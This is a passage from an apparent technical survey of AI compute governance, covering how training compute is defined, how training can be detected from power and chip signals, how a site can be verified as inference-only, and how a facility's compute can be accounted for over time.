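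To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and recalculates them when it needs them. If it repeats the whole forward pass, the chips do about 8*P* operations per token instead of 6*P*, or a third more. The EU guidelines exclude the repeated operations from training compute, while Casper and colleagues would include them. A verifier who compares a developer's declared total with measurements from the chips needs to know which rule the developer followed.

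### When the purpose becomes clear later

In March, a customer asks a model to fix a computer program, and chips at the northern site run inference to generate an answer. In September, the developer selects that conversation as training data. Under the second definition, the March inference then counts as training compute.

Other work can change category in the same way. In the EU, an exploratory run doesn't count if staff only learn from it, but if they later use its weights to start a new model, the compute that produced those weights does count. A test that began as a measurement contributes to the model once its answers go into the training data.

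It's also unclear how much of the earlier inference compute to reclassify as training compute. Suppose a company spends 10²⁶ FLOP a year answering customers and later trains on 1% of the conversations. If those conversations took an average amount of compute, generating them took 10²⁴ FLOP. A literal reading of the EU's rule on discarded data might count the full 10²⁶, since the company picked 1% of its outputs and left the rest. But that rule exists because the developer needed the rejected samples to find the good ones. Here the company would have answered the other customers anyway, so 10²⁴ seems fairer.

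A cloud company renting out the chips can't answer these questions at the time. According to *Governing Through the Cloud*, compute providers can probably work out whether a large job is training or inference and how much compute it uses, but without access to the customer's code and data, they can't currently verify what data a model trained on. In March, even the customer may not have decided what to do with the outputs.

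This is a reason to record the measurement separately from the label. Each entry would list the chips, the dates, the number of FLOP, and hashes of the model and its outputs, all fixed by a commitment made when the work happened. The purpose would go in a separate field that the developer could update, with the date of the change and the old label still visible. In September, the company would mark the selected conversations as training data, and the northern site's total for March would stay the same. If the company had recorded only a monthly total for "inference", nobody could tell which 10²⁴ FLOP to relabel as training.

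A training transcript contains hashes of the training examples, which a verifier could compare with the hashes of earlier outputs. This comparison only works for exact copies, and developers usually filter and edit their data, so they would also have to record which outputs went into each dataset. Casper and colleagues propose itemized reports that would provide part of this information by listing each activity's purpose, the compute it used and how the developer calculated that figure.

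Itemized records would also make it easier to change the definition, because a regulator could recalculate an old total under a new rule, which it can't do with a single number. The European Commission says its list of exclusions may change as technology evolves. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definition of a frontier model, and must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

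The drawback is uncertainty for developers, since a model could cross a threshold months after its release if someone trains it on old conversations. The European Commission already asks developers whose models start below the threshold to keep monitoring their compute throughout the model's life. California, by contrast, wants simple definitions that let a developer know before training whether the law will apply. That favors a narrower count, or one based on planned compute. A regulator could use such a count to decide which developers the law covers and still require a full record of what the chips did.

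## Recognizing training from power and hardware signals

The operator supplies the labels in a facility's records, so a verifier needs an independent way to check them, such as measuring the facility's power draw. Large training runs make power draw rise and fall in a regular rhythm, while answering customers' requests usually doesn't. A verifier could put its own meter on the supply cables and look for the rhythm without seeing any code, data or weights. Researchers have only simulated this for a whole facility, but they have tested similar methods on real chips.

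### Why training has a rhythm

In a large training run, each accelerator processes its own share of a batch, then exchanges gradients with the others over the network. The next iteration can't start until the exchange finishes. Power draw is high during the calculation and usually drops during the exchange. Because thousands of chips go through these phases at nearly the same time, the changes in power add up instead of averaging out. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, model a cycle that repeats about once a second.

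*EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a way to smooth power swings, says a large cluster may shed 80–95% of its load within a fraction of a second at the end of an iteration. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) describes the exchange as a brief spike in power. This disagreement shouldn't matter much for a detector that looks for repetition, since the pattern repeats either way.

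Inference is less regular. Requests arrive at random times and need answers of different lengths, and the software adds and removes requests at every step. The resulting fluctuations have no single rate.

Grid operators have seen this kind of rhythm in practice. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026), a review, cites a yearlong record from the US utility Dominion with a cycle of about 0.40 hertz, or one cycle every 2.5 seconds. The cycle at first looked like a grid stability problem.

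### A simulated data center

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether a large training run could be detected from a whole site's power draw. They had no measurements from a real facility, so they simulated two versions of one data center. In the first, a single training run accounts for 90% of the peak power, and in the second, inference replaces that run. Both versions also contain four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs, so the detector has to pick out a large run among small ones.

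The simulated training follows Ko and Zhu's model, running 0.5 to 1.5 iterations a second, with power dropping by about 30% during each exchange. Kimpson and colleagues added a slow drift in the iteration rate, because one overheating chip or congested network link can slow a whole run for seconds or hours. They wrote their own inference model and gave it large fluctuations to make the test harder.

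The meter can be fairly simple, as long as the operator can't tamper with it. It has to take at least two readings a second, or about 3.4 if it filters out fast changes, and average each reading over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, the detection rate falls to 33%. Averaging over a full second has a similar effect because the highs and lows of a whole cycle cancel out.

The detection method comes from passive sonar and searches for gravitational waves, where the signal also drifts. It works like this:

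1. Cut a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
2. In each frame, measure the strength of the fluctuations at 23 rates between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz, relative to the typical strength in that frame.
3. Put the frames side by side and find the path through them that stays on the strongest rates while changing rate as little as possible.
4. Report training if the path's score is above a threshold.

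The score is

V = (1/N) × [Σ Lⱼ − Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁|],

where *N* is the number of frames, *Lⱼ* is the natural logarithm of the relative strength at the path's position in frame *j*, and *kⱼ* is that position on the scale of 23 rates. Suppose a training rhythm is five times as strong as the typical fluctuation. It earns ln 5 ≈ 1.6 per frame. If it moves by one position every other frame, it loses an average of 0.5, which leaves a score of 1.1. The threshold was about 0.91, and an inference recording that Kimpson and colleagues give as an example scored 0.73.

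With the threshold set so that 1% of recordings without a large training run would cause a false alarm, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs, even with the largest drift tested. With moderate drift, it detected all of them, while a simpler test for a fixed rate detected only 23%.

They also tried eight kinds of disguise, at 46 settings in total. At 43 of those settings, the method still detected at least 95% of the recordings. The strongest disguise they found hid training in 73% of recordings. It didn't slow the chips down, but the model learned less from the same amount of computation, so in one experiment a 30-million-parameter model needed 93% more compute to reach the same result, or 81% more after tuning. Another version of the disguise needed 267% more and was easier to detect.

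Nobody has tested whether the 93% penalty also applies to large models. If it did, a hidden run that would normally take the southern site 60 days would take about 116.

### False alarms over a day

A false-alarm rate of 1% sounds low, but a day contains 288 five-minute recordings. An honest site would therefore cause

288 × 0.01 ≈ 2.9

false alarms a day on average, or about 173 in 60 days. It would have only a 6% chance of getting through a day without one.

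As with mismatched records, the verifier can combine evidence from many recordings instead of acting on a single alarm. If false alarms are independent, an honest site has less than a 0.1% chance of causing ten or more alarms in a day. A run that the method detects in 27% of recordings would cause about 78 alarms a day.

Kimpson and colleagues use a version of this idea that lets the verifier stop at any time. They turn each recording into a multiplier,

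1 / (2√p),

where *p* is the share of honest recordings that score at least as high. If only 1% do, the multiplier is 5. If half do, it is about 0.7. The verifier multiplies these numbers together as the recordings come in and raises an alarm if the product passes 1,000. Five recordings in a row with a *p* of 1% would be enough, since 5⁵ = 3,125. At an honest site the multiplier averages 1, which limits the chance of ever reaching 1,000 to 0.1%, however long the verifier watches. In the simulation, 3 of 2,000 honest days caused an alarm, which is consistent with that limit.

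This test caught 44% of runs with the strongest disguise within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Watching for longer wouldn't help much with the remaining 13%, because for nearly all of them the evidence didn't grow on average. The method detected some of these runs in only about 2% of recordings, or six a day. An honest site would have that many false alarms about one day in 14.

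A verifier should also trust an alarm less when hidden training is rare. Suppose it watches 1,000 sites for a day, and ten of them contain a training run with the strongest disguise. It would catch about nine of those runs and raise about one false alarm. If only one site contained such a run, an alarm would be slightly more likely to be false than true.

If a facility has a regular load other than training, almost every recording could trigger a false alarm, and combining the recordings would make the verifier more confident in the wrong answer. Kimpson and colleagues therefore recommend setting the threshold with recordings made at the facility itself when the verifier knows no training is taking place.

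### Measurements closer to the chip

Work on identifying jobs from hardware signals began with cooperative users. *Governing Through the Cloud* cites a classifier with 95% accuracy, and Ansari describes that result as identifying AI training. The original experiment, by Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022) in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, used readings such as temperature, memory use and power to classify 3,430 labeled jobs on an MIT supercomputer by type of model. It didn't compare training with inference, and nobody was trying to hide anything. *Governing Through the Cloud* also warns that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

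Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether nine readings that Nvidia chips already report can reveal training. They took the readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 43–87% on the hardest disguised workloads, designed by someone who knew how an earlier version of the classifier worked. After it was retrained on those disguises, the classifier caught all of them. It also caught at least 99.6% of disguised runs that used several GPUs, which is encouraging because the runs that matter most to a regulator use thousands.

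The false-positive rate was 3.06%. If that rate applied to each chip at an honest inference site with 50,000 chips, the classifier would wrongly flag about 1,530 chips at any moment, so the verifier would have to combine evidence across chips as well as over time. The readings also come from the operator's own hardware and software, so the method needs tamper-resistant counters, which don't exist yet.

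An external probe avoids that problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 workloads unrelated to AI, including an idle chip. Their classifier told training, inference and other work apart with 97% accuracy on models it hadn't seen. The clearest sign of training was a drop in power when the chip updated the weights, because it spends that time mostly moving data to and from memory.

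Gargiulo and Kulp then tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28–69%. For each disguise, they tested a classifier trained on the other three. It caught at least 99% of runs for three of the disguises, but only 48–88% for the fourth, depending on the model. Adding a rule that targets the weight update raised detection of the fourth to at least 98%.

| Study | Where it measures | Undisguised work | Hardest disguise | Evidence |
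|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues | The site's power supply | At least 96% of training detected | 27% of five-minute recordings, 87% of day-long runs | Simulation |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One chip's power cables | 97% accuracy | 48–88%, or at least 98% with the extra rule | One H200 |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Counters on the chip | 98.2% accuracy, including disguised runs | 43–87% | Nine GPU types, up to eight GPUs at once |

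The percentages aren't directly comparable, since each study used different workloads and disguises. A more practical difference is the equipment the verifier has to install. A site needs only a few power meters on its main supply, but the northern site would need 50,000 probes to cover every chip. Probes also raise a confidentiality problem, because, as Gargiulo and Kulp note, other researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the structure and weights of models. A meter that takes a few readings a second for a whole building would probably reveal much less.

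### What a power signal leaves open

A regular rhythm shows that the chips are following a schedule, but not why. Kimpson and colleagues gave their simulated detectors five loads that resembled training but produced no trained model. These included a repetitive calculation unrelated to AI, inference requests arriving at regular intervals, and a chip's own power controller. Three classifiers labeled each load as training at least 97% of the time. Some ordinary AI work, such as testing a finished model on a large batch of questions, may also be mistaken for training.

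A verifier can also miss training, because some operators smooth their power draw to protect the grid and their own equipment. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a system that completely removed the training pulses from the power draw of a very large cluster. A steady reading is therefore weak evidence that no training took place. If separate equipment does the smoothing, the verifier can put a second meter between that equipment and the chips.

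Reinforcement learning is even harder to recognize from power signals. In the earlier two-site example, the northern site, which generated the outputs, would probably look like ordinary inference. The southern site, which updated the weights, might show a training rhythm, but perhaps a faint one, because the updates used only a tenth of its capacity. The compute that a power meter can identify as training therefore comes closest to the narrowest definition of training compute.

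The rhythm also doesn't show which model the chips are training, or whether the operator has declared the run. Total energy use gives only a rough idea of the amount of computation, because the energy needed for an operation depends on the number format and the data. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) showed that on Nvidia A100s, hidden work equal to 41% of a chip's capacity could pass as part of its declared work. In the worst case, the paper could rule out only amounts above 116%. (This can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work.) Repeating the declared work to measure its energy use could lower the worst case to about 34%, but the verifier would also need to know the chip's clock speed, and no method of checking that is ready for use.

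The largest gap is the lack of measurements from real facilities. Ko and Zhu couldn't test their training model against facility-scale data because companies keep it private, and Kimpson and colleagues haven't checked their inference model against real power records. In April 2026, Ansari found no published false-positive rate for detecting training from power use. Several have appeared since, but none comes from a working data center.

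### Checking an operator's declaration

These signals are more useful if the operator must first declare what its chips are doing. The verifier can then check whether the power draw fits the declaration, which is easier than identifying an unknown job.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on a real H200. The verifier first records the chip's current during permitted work, in this case inference and idling, and later looks for current that differs from those recordings. It needs no examples of training or of ways to disguise it. During a day of testing, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

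That false-alarm result is weaker than it sounds, because the chip was idle for all but about half an hour of those 8.8 hours. The half hour of inference produced no false alarms, but such a short test can't rule out a true rate of six an hour. The test also used only one chip and one small model. A cloud provider's customers run many kinds of work, and the reference recordings would have to cover all of them.

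When Kimpson used recordings from a single day, the check flagged 29% of the same kind of inference on other days. If the recordings are incomplete or contain undeclared training, the monitor can also miss hidden training and show no sign of a fault. Kimpson therefore recommends that the verifier supervise the recordings, spread them over several days, and regularly test the monitor with work it should flag.

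An alarm from this monitor means only that the work was undeclared, since the alarm also sounded almost continuously when the chip ran undeclared work unrelated to AI. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads to an investigation but doesn't establish a violation. If the southern site had declared only inference and its meter showed a training rhythm, the inspector could ask for an explanation and then use recomputation or network-tap records to check it.

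A meter could also help check declared training, although nobody has tested this. Suppose the northern site's transcript lists a million steps over 60 days, or one every 5.2 seconds. The site's power draw should then rise and fall at about that rate, and the rhythm should stop whenever the log records a crash. This rhythm is slower than the range Kimpson and colleagues searched, but a verifier could extend the range by using longer frames. A match wouldn't prove that the chips did the declared calculations, but the inspector could ask about any hours that didn't match. If the company presented the same transcript at the southern site, the transcript would also have to match the power record there.

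## Showing that a data center does no training

An operator may also need to show that a site did no training. Suppose a treaty pauses the training of new models but lets companies keep serving finished ones to customers, and the company with two data centers declares that its southern site runs only inference. The verifier then has to check that none of the site's 50,000 chips trained anything, which is called inference-only verification. Engineers have tested parts of it on a few chips, but nobody has run a complete system.

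### One record or all of them

To prove that a data center did no training, a developer needs a record of everything its chips did, because training could have taken place in any part left unrecorded. Proving that a run did take place requires only one good record. Over 60 days, the southern site has 3 million chip-days. If the verifier can account for 2.9 million of them, the remaining 100,000 are enough for about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% utilization, or 11 times the compute used to train GPT-3.

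The verifier also can't list in advance every program that would count as training. Rice's theorem shows that no procedure can correctly decide whether every possible program has a given behavior. An operator could write a training program unlike any existing one, and a classifier built on known programs might miss it.

Researchers have instead looked for a property that ordinary inference has and large-scale training can't have, so that a verifier can rule out such training by confirming the property.

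### Proofs of compartmentalization

In *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, Reuter and colleagues propose such a property. A site's work is compartmentalized if the operator can divide all the traffic going in and out into pairs of an input *x* and an output *y*, such that

y = F(x), |x| ≤ a, |y| ≤ b, and cost(x) ≤ c.

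Here F is a fixed program consisting of the model's weights and the inference code, both of which the operator commits to beforehand. The input and output have sizes |x| and |y|, cost(x) is the computation needed to produce y from x, and *a*, *b* and *c* are limits set in advance.

A customer's question and the model's answer form one such pair. Even a request of a million tokens takes up only about 2 megabytes, and the answer doesn't depend on what other customers asked.

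A large training run doesn't divide up this way, because the final weights depend on all of the training data. A run on a trillion tokens is 30 to 100 times smaller than a modern pre-training run, but as a single computation it still needs 2 terabytes of input, a million times as much as the longest request. It also exceeds the limit on computation. Training takes 6*P* operations per token and inference takes 2*P*, so the run takes about 3 million times as much computation as that request.

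The operator could try to present each training step as a separate computation. But each step starts from the weights and running totals that the previous step produced, which count as input because they aren't part of the fixed program. For a model the size of Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, they take up about 10 to 20 terabytes, which is 5 to 10 million times the size of the longest request. One of the paper's authors estimates that any large training run would exceed at least one of the limits by a factor of a million or more.

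In outline, the verifier would check a site in five steps:

1. The operator commits to the weights and the inference code.
2. Network taps hash everything that enters or leaves each group of chips.
3. The operator sorts the recorded traffic into pairs of inputs and outputs.
4. The verifier picks pairs at random, and a separate replay machine runs the committed program on each input.
5. The verifier compares the hashes and checks that the sizes and the amount of computation are within the limits.

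The verifier doesn't have to read the code, the weights or the customers' messages, so the replay can run on a machine the operator trusts. This is a big advantage when rival governments are involved. If the verifier supplied the machine, it could read the program and judge directly whether the program was training a model, but the operator's secrets might leak.

Sampling works well here because each pair can contain only a little computation. If the replay machine repeats one pair in 1,000, it has a 95% chance of catching an operator who slips in 3,000 false pairs. If each false pair used as much computation as a million-token request, all 3,000 would use about 0.1% of the computation in the trillion-token run.

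The argument assumes that all traffic passes through the taps, since a hidden cable or a drive carried out of the building would bypass the check. It also assumes that the replay reproduces honest outputs, and that the committed program stays fixed or changes only with the verifier's approval. Reuter and colleagues argue only that a site couldn't pass while doing a frontier training run, so a much smaller run might fit within the limits.

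### Reproducing outputs exactly

As with repeated training steps, any tolerance for mismatched outputs gives an operator room to hide unreported work. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) argues that auditors don't have to accept approximate matches. It finds that common inference software is deterministic, but its outputs depend on the conditions of the run. An operator who recorded those conditions could let an auditor reproduce an output bit for bit.

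Joshua Clymer's *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* reports that prototypes still tolerate mismatches in about 1% of the output. Clymer estimates that a rack of about 100 chips serving text could manage with 100 kilobytes of traffic per second. The southern site would have 500 such racks, so the verifier couldn't check about 43 gigabytes a day, which is 1% of their maximum output. A tolerance of 0.01% would reduce this to 0.43 gigabytes a day.

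A zero-knowledge proof could replace the replay machine. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* described FlashProve, a system a company could use to commit to a model and then prove that a given response came from it. One possible use Anthropic lists is checking compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

Sampling can make some slow proofs useful. Say proving one token takes a million times as much computation as generating it, and the site uses 0.1% of its compute for proofs. It can then prove one token in a billion. An operator could falsify about a billion tokens, or a few gigabytes of text, before it should expect to get caught, which is probably tolerable. But the proof may have to cover all the text before the token too. With 10,000 earlier tokens, the proof could take 10,000 times as long, and the operator could falsify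 about 10 trillion tokens. That is tens of terabytes, more than the 10 to 20 terabytes needed to copy out the state of a Kimi K3 training run.

### Limits on links between servers

A simpler measure is to limit how fast data can move between servers, which would slow the exchange of gradients in training. Inference needs less of this communication because each copy of the model can process requests without exchanging data with the others.

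Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimated the difference for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. Its gradients take up 1.34 terabytes. A server that sends and receives that much every ten seconds handles about 270 gigabytes per second. For inference, a group of 72 chips that each process 10,000 tokens per second, at two bytes per token, needs only

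72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.4 megabytes per second.

In a test on four Nvidia A100 chips in two servers, training produced 2 to 3 gigabytes of traffic per second between the servers, while text inference averaged about 10 kilobytes per second. Image generation came closest to causing a false alarm, peaking at 700 kilobytes per second, below the proposed limit of 1 megabyte per second.

They also tested a published training method that needs far less communication. It reduced total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but its bursts still reached 150 to 200 megabytes per second and set off the alarm. This is encouraging, although they tested only a basic version of one method on a small model. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful decentralized training run so far reached only about 0.1% of frontier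 scale, and nobody knows how well such methods would work on the largest models.

The test didn't cover security. The monitoring software ran on the prover's own servers, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call this version "trivially spoofable". A real system would need separate devices on the cables. It would also have to allow for loading a model onto the servers, which briefly exceeds the limit.

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* adds two restrictions. Each group of chips would have only enough memory to serve the largest current models, and a router would send each request to a random group, which makes it hard for groups to cooperate on training. Lucid Computing, which is developing the system, estimates that training a model ten times the size of today's largest would then take at least 350 times as many chip-hours. Its example run, which takes 69 million chip-hours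 without restrictions, would take 50,000 chips of the same type about 55 years.

That estimate comes from an AI-generated analysis of a design that nobody has built or tried to defeat. It also depends on the traffic limit, and raising the limit tenfold would reduce the penalty to a factor of 35. Lucid Computing acknowledges that the design gives weaker guarantees against entirely new training methods and against models smaller than today's largest.

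The proposed limits differ widely, even after adjusting for the number of chips that share a connection:

| Proposal | Limit | Chips sharing it | Limit per chip | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer | 100 kilobytes per second | About 100 | 1 kilobyte per second | Estimate from Google's text traffic |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 1 megabyte per second | 2 | 500 kilobytes per second | Test on four chips |
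| Lucid Computing | 125 megabytes per second | 72 | 1.7 megabytes per second | Calculation |

The limits differ largely because they have to allow different kinds of inference. Clymer assumes that the site handles only text, while Lucid Computing allows for customers who upload many images. A treaty that let every site offer every kind of AI service would therefore need a much looser limit, which would hinder hidden training less. No limit on links between servers would stop a training run small enough to fit inside one server or group.

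### Wiping memory between checks

A slow link can still carry a lot of data over several weeks, and a server could build up the results of a hidden run in that time. Regularly wiping the server's memory would delete those results. After each wipe, the operator would reload only the committed weights.

Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes a way to check that a server's memory has been erased without trusting the operator. The verifier sends the server a random starting number, and the server uses it to compute enough values to fill its entire memory. The verifier then asks for the values at random locations and allows very little time for each reply. A server that kept other data would have had to leave out some of the values, and it wouldn't have time to recompute them.

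The values have to be slow to recompute for this to work. Each one is a hash that depends on earlier ones:

L(n) = H(n ∘ L(p₁) ∘ … ∘ L(pₖ)),

where L(n) is the value for location *n*, and p₁ to pₖ are the locations it depends on. The main processor in Amodo Design's test could calculate 40.9 million hashes per second, or 40,900 in the 1 millisecond allowed for a reply. Amodo Design therefore stored only values that would take at least 65,536 hashes to rebuild.

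The paper's first demonstration, on a Raspberry Pi (a very small, cheap computer), wiped more than 1,900 megabytes of the 2 gigabytes of working memory. A later test used a server with Nvidia H200 chips. Scaling up from that test, the paper estimates that wiping the working memory of a newer GB200 server would take 43 minutes.

Disks are much slower to wipe. Filling a 1-terabyte drive took about an hour and 35 minutes, so a GB200 system with 15 terabytes of storage could take over 24 hours. The wipe also has to cover all of the storage at once, because otherwise data could move from one part to another. One solution would be to keep the disks outside the servers that need wiping. Some space can't be wiped because it holds the software that carries out the wipe, but Amodo Design expects this to be less than 1 gibibyte (about 1.07 gigabytes). It hasn't yet worked out how to wipe other equipment,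 such as network switches.

Wiping servers and limiting how fast data can enter them are much stronger measures together than either is alone. A 43-minute wipe once a day would take up about 3% of the site's working time. With incoming data limited to 1 megabyte per second, at most 86 gigabytes could enter a server between wipes, which is less than 1% of the 10 to 20 terabytes that a training step for a model like Kimi K3 starts from.

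### When the updates happen elsewhere

Link limits and memory wipes both rely on training needing much more communication than inference. That isn't always true of reinforcement learning, where inference can take up most of the computation. If a smaller, undeclared site updated the weights, the southern site could do most of a training run's computation while appearing to serve customers. Sarbakysh and Moskvin didn't test reinforcement learning, and they warn that their limits may not work against it.

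Clymer treats hidden compute as the main obstacle to inference-only verification. In Clymer's example, the developer generates outputs with 95% of its compute, all at inspected sites, and updates the model with the other 5%, at hidden sites. Hiding 5% is plausible, since intelligence agencies' past estimates of other countries' hidden military equipment had a median error of about 15%. Clymer concludes that checks like the current prototypes would hardly slow training.

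Clymer also proposes three stronger measures, any one of which would probably make this kind of training impractical with current algorithms:

- **Account for over 95% of the site's computation or memory.** The verifier works out how much the declared requests needed and compares it with the site's capacity. The developer could then secretly use no more than 5% of the site, which adds little to what it could already do at hidden sites.
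- **Wipe the memory every few minutes.** The site would lose each updated model before it had finished receiving it.
- **Reduce the output that the verifier can't check to below 0.01%.** Too little of the generated material would then get out to be useful for training.

Published tests fall well short of the second and third targets. The wipe took 43 minutes, but the target is one every few minutes, and the 1% tolerance is 100 times too high. Clymer first called it an open question whether any of the three was feasible on short notice, but later added that accounting for memory and recomputing outputs would probably be workable. Clymer thinks such measures could delay training by at least a year, unless powerful AI systems were already speeding up the search for new training methods.

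Compartmentalization addresses this problem more directly. After each update, the southern site would be running new weights, and an exact replay wouldn't match unless the operator had committed to them. Reinforcement learning can update the weights every few minutes, while a company that only serves customers might change its model every few weeks. A verifier who limited how often the weights could change would block most such runs and cause honest companies little trouble.

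In the remaining case, which no replay can detect, the southern site runs an approved model with fixed weights and produces text that another site later uses to train a different model. Every output would match because the southern site did only inference. Under the broad definition of training, which counts all contributing work, the southern site took part in training, but the evidence is at the other site.

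### Which kind of verification to build first

*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) recommends a plan, called Plan A, in which the United States and China act to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than humans, until 2040. Verification would start with inference-only sites and add verified training later. It would rely on the measures described above, including link limits, memory wipes and recomputation.

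The main argument for this order is that it would make a pause in training much less costly. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, writes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the verification tools aren't ready, so a pause today would probably mean shutting data centers down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Inference-only verification would let the data centers turn back on. It is also easier to try out. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* recommends an inference-only demonstration as the first pilot.

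Elizabeth Lui's *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (December 1, 2026) warns against committing all or most technical and political effort to that approach. Lui says that verifying training, for example by checking that a run stays below a FLOP limit, is probably harder but would allow some training to continue. She doesn't call inference-only verification useless or argue for going straight to verifying training.

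That difference matters because governments may never agree to a full pause. Existing laws in the EU and California allow training but impose duties on large models, so their regulators need to know how big a training run was. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues designed their zero-knowledge method with such size thresholds in mind.

Inference-only verification can be useful even without a pause. If the company could show that its southern site did only inference, the regulator could concentrate its training checks on the northern one. Cankaya describes network taps and random sampling as a platform for many kinds of rule, so equipment bought for an inference-only pilot would also help verify training later.

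Some of the people behind *AI 2040* have since proposed a less restrictive first step. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much compute they use for AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the figures. Lifland argues that nearly every plan for slowing AI, except switching off the chips, depends on this information. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) consider basic audits too weak to verify a slowdown, but estimate that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. This is close to the 5% that Clymer's first measure would allow, though the two figures measure slightly different things.

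### Evidence that would help decide

Whether to pause training or only limit it is a political choice, but experiments could settle much of the technical disagreement. The most useful experiment would be a reinforcement-learning run on a large cluster with link limits, memory wipes and recomputation in place together. If the model improved almost as fast as usual, Lui's warning would seem correct. If progress nearly stopped while customers noticed little difference, the case for starting with inference would be much stronger.

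Training verification needs a similar test. Its methods have worked on models of up to 14 billion parameters, and several don't cover reinforcement learning. Successfully verifying a run on thousands of chips, including a reinforcement-learning stage, would weaken the argument for postponing training verification.

The share of chips at undeclared sites also affects how strict the checks need to be. Suppose that share is *u*, and the checks make training at declared sites *S* times slower. The fraction of the original training capacity that remains is about

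u + (1 − u) / S.

The *AI 2040* plan's optimistic estimate is that only 0.1% of the world's compute would escape monitoring. In that case, raising the slowdown from 20-fold to 1,000-fold reduces the remaining capacity from about 5% to 0.2%, which could justify a lot of extra equipment. If 5% of chips are hidden, the same improvement only reduces the remaining capacity from about 10% to 5%, and better checks at declared sites can't reduce it below that 5%. A government might then gain more by looking for the hidden chips.

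## Accounting for all of a facility's compute over time

A government that allows training but puts duties on large runs can't simply ask a data center to show that it did none. One site may do declared training, serve customers and run other jobs on the same chips. The verifier then has to check that these uses left too little capacity for an undeclared run. Researchers call this compute accounting, and it rests on a balance:

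capacity = proved training + verified other use + idle time + unexplained compute.

A facility's capacity is the amount of computation its chips could have done at peak speed over the whole period. The verifier confirms how much of that capacity was used for training, used for other work, or left idle, and the rest is unexplained compute.

Baker and colleagues describe the goal as confirming that declared uses account for a high fraction of the compute a prover used, ideally all of it. Earlier work used the term more narrowly, for an estimate of how much compute one customer consumed. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart put the burden of proof on the operator, which keeps a registry of what its chips did, lets the verifier check the entries, and then argues that the remaining unverified chip-hours are too few for a violation. Some entries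 show that the chips ran a particular job, while others show only that the chips couldn't have done something, such as join a large training run over a slow network link.

### A 90-day balance

Suppose a data center has 100,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and the verifier draws up a balance for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. The capacity is

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 million ≈ 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

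The operator has proved a training run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 40% utilization, the run took up 2 × 10²⁶ / 0.4 = 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of capacity, or 64% of the total. The verifier has also confirmed that inference took 25% of the chip time and that the chips were idle for 5%.

| Entry | Chip-days | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Proved training | 5.79 million | 64.3% |
| Verified inference | 2.25 million | 25.0% |
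| Idle time | 0.45 million | 5.0% |
| Unexplained | 0.51 million | 5.7% |
| Total | 9 million | 100% |

The unexplained 5.7% may not sound like much, but at 40% utilization it could supply

0.057 × 7.8 × 10²⁶ × 0.4 ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

of training, which is above the EU's line of 10²⁵. To exclude a run of that size, the verifier would need a remainder below

10²⁵ / (0.4 × 7.8 × 10²⁶) ≈ 3.2%.

The same balance would satisfy a regulator that cared only about California's threshold of 10²⁶, because a run of that size would need 32% of the chip time. Larger sites are harder to check, because a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need only 0.32% of the chip time at a site with a million chips. Baker and colleagues think checks based on outside measurements suit rules that can tolerate sizable errors. They expect this mainly in the early years of an agreement, because chips are becoming more plentiful and reaching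 a given level of AI ability is taking less compute.

The verifier also has to confirm the idle time. If it relied only on the operator's claim for that 5%, the chip time available for hidden work would rise to 10.7%, enough for 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Baker and colleagues suggest counting active chip-hours with an electricity meter on each server's power supply, backed by cameras and tamper-evident packaging.

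Hidden work could also run faster than declared work if it used 8-bit numbers and the declared work used 16-bit ones. Many AI chips do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers. At twice the speed, the unexplained 5.7% could supply 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Number format also mattered in the power analysis by Kimpson and colleagues, where the upper limit on hidden work fell by about 43% if the verifier knew that the work used 16-bit numbers.

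### How utilization changes the result

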